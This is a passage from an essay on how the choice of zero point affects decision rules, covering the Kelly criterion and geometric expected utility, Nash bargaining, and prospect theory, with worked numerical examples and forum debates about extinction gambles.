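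(1 + f)^q · (1 − f)^p

This is a geometric mean, and it is highest when f = q − p. If the wire is right 60% of the time, he should bet 20% of his money each time, and his money will then grow by about 2% per bet. Betting everything would maximise his expected wealth, which after 20 bets would be 38 times his starting money, but he would have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left. Kelly showed that a gambler who bets the fraction q − p will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of one who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

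Kelly stressed that his rule does not depend on how the gambler values money. It works because winnings multiply over repeated bets, which requires that the gambler can reinvest them and vary his stake. If he could bet only one dollar a week, he should maximise his expected winnings. Kelly conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler compared being broke with having a fortune.

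Zero here means having nothing left to bet, which is a fact about the gambler's situation. It's still easy to put zero in the wrong place, because the prizes have to be added to total wealth before taking the geometric mean. A commenter on Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) considers a coin toss that pays one cent or $100. Someone who already has $1,000 would end up with $1,000.01 or $1,100, and the geometric mean of those is $1,048.81. The geometric mean of the prizes alone is $1, which wrongly suggests that the toss is worth only a dollar.

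### Applying the geometric mean beyond money

Garrabrant recommends the geometric mean for "natural features" of the world or the self, such as wealth or the probability one gave to the right answer. Unlike utility, these quantities have a natural zero and are never negative. One commenter observed that if utility has a lower limit, adding a constant can make every value positive. Another asked how large the constant should be, since its size can change which option has the highest geometric mean.

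*Should we maximize the geometric expectation* applies the rule to a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second populated Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. If each Earth is worth 1 and there is no other life, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.02, so an expected utility maximiser accepts it. Its geometric mean is 0 because destroying this Earth leaves a utility of 0, so a geometric maximiser refuses it. The post's author finds the refusal more intuitive.

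The refusal depends on the rest of the universe being worth nothing. If there are 24 other planets as good as Earth, accepting leads to a total value of 26 or 24, while declining gives 25, and the geometric maximiser is almost exactly indifferent. With 100 such planets, it accepts. An agent deciding whether to risk the Earth would then have reason to study distant galaxies that its choice cannot affect. The post's author doesn't find this absurd, arguing that a 10% chance of killing ten people matters more if only ten are left. That is plausible if they are the last people anywhere, but much less plausible if the others live on planets that will never interact with theirs.

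*Flipping Out*, another forum post, defends a similar bet, in which one side of a coin ends the world and the other slightly more than doubles everything one values. "Double" only has a meaning relative to a zero point. If it means twice as far above extinction, on a scale built from the agent's preferences among gambles, then anyone who accepts the description must already prefer to take the bet. A defender of the geometric mean therefore needs a measure of goodness that doesn't come from gambles. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation* assumes such a measure, so two people can agree about how good every outcome is and still average the numbers differently.

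Even with such a measure, Kelly's argument gives little support for the refusal. It concerns repeated bets with adjustable stakes, whereas a gamble with extinction puts everything at stake and may come only once. The geometric mean also conflicts with what people would choose for themselves. Suppose the last thousand people on Earth can either take a 51% chance that all of them survive or have 500 of them, picked at random, survive for certain. Each person has a 51% chance of surviving under the first option and a 50% chance under the second, but the geometric mean favors the second because the first has a mean of 0, since it might leave no survivors.

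Finally, the rule doesn't work for futures worse than its zero. A power such as (−5)^0.7 is not a real number, so the rule gives no answer to Pettigrew's choice between the two charities if non-existence is set at 0. Setting the miserable future at 0 instead would give both charities a score of 0, because that future remains possible with either one.

### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can all gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. They should choose the deal that maximises

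(u_A − d_A)·(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the parties' utilities from the deal, and d_A and d_B are their utilities if they reach no agreement. Garrabrant counts this as another use of the geometric mean, taken over people instead of outcomes.

Suppose two countries can divide 100 units of benefit any way they like. Without a deal, A keeps a status quo worth 10 and B keeps one worth 40. The product of their gains over the status quo is highest when A gets 35 and B gets 65, so that each gains 25. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the deal stays the same. This is an advantage over maximizing the sum of utilities, which would require a common unit for the two countries. Adding 1,000 to all of A's utilities also changes nothing, as long as the 1,000 is also added to the value of A's status quo.

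Moving the disagreement point alone does change the deal. If a mediator gives extinction a utility of 0 for both countries and multiplies their utilities without first subtracting the status quo values, the countries split evenly, 50 each. B's gain over the status quo falls from 25 to 10. The mediator has treated extinction as what happens if the talks fail, when both countries would carry on as before.

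If failing to reach a deal really would mean a war that killed everyone, 0 is a suitable utility for that war as long as the other utilities measure how much better each outcome is than the war. How bad the war is for each country then affects how they divide the gains. If the war is worth 0 to B and −60 to A, and the deal still divides 100 units, A gets 20 and B gets 80, so the country that would lose more from the war gets the worse deal.

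Defenders of the rule can thus say that the facts fix the zero, since it is what will happen without an agreement. This is clearest when the parties can't change those facts. But a country that can threaten to make failed talks worse for its rival can improve its own terms. An agent who had its moral views bargain with each other wouldn't need to choose a common unit, but would have to decide what counts as the talks failing.

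### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. It evaluates outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. The full theory also makes each further unit of gain or loss matter less, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. Counting every loss double is enough to show the effect of moving the reference point:

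| Reference point | 4 for certain | Even chance of 1 or 9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | Gamble |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 for certain |
| 9 | −10 | −8 | Gamble |

In the second row, the gamble is an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 3, so it scores 0.5·5 − 0.5·2·3 = −0.5. Adding 10 to every outcome and to the reference point would not change any of the scores.

The choice between the risky and safe policies can reverse in the same way, even though extinction keeps a utility of 0. If extinction is the reference point, every outcome with survivors is a gain, and the risky policy scores higher, at 90 to 88.2. If the reference point is instead the safe policy's outcome with survivors, which has a utility of 90, extinction is a loss of 90 that counts as 180. The risky policy then scores 0.9·10 − 0.1·180 = −9, and the safe policy scores higher, at −0.02·180 = −3.6.

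Tversky and Kahneman showed how easily the wording of a question can move the reference point. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same options, described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The first wording encourages people to count lives saved, starting from all 600 being dead, while the second encourages them to count deaths, starting from everyone being alive.

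In prospect theory, the zero point is whatever a person currently treats as normal, often the status quo or what they expected to happen. This is a reasonable assumption for predicting choices, but it gives a government no reason to change its policy when someone describes the same deaths in different words.
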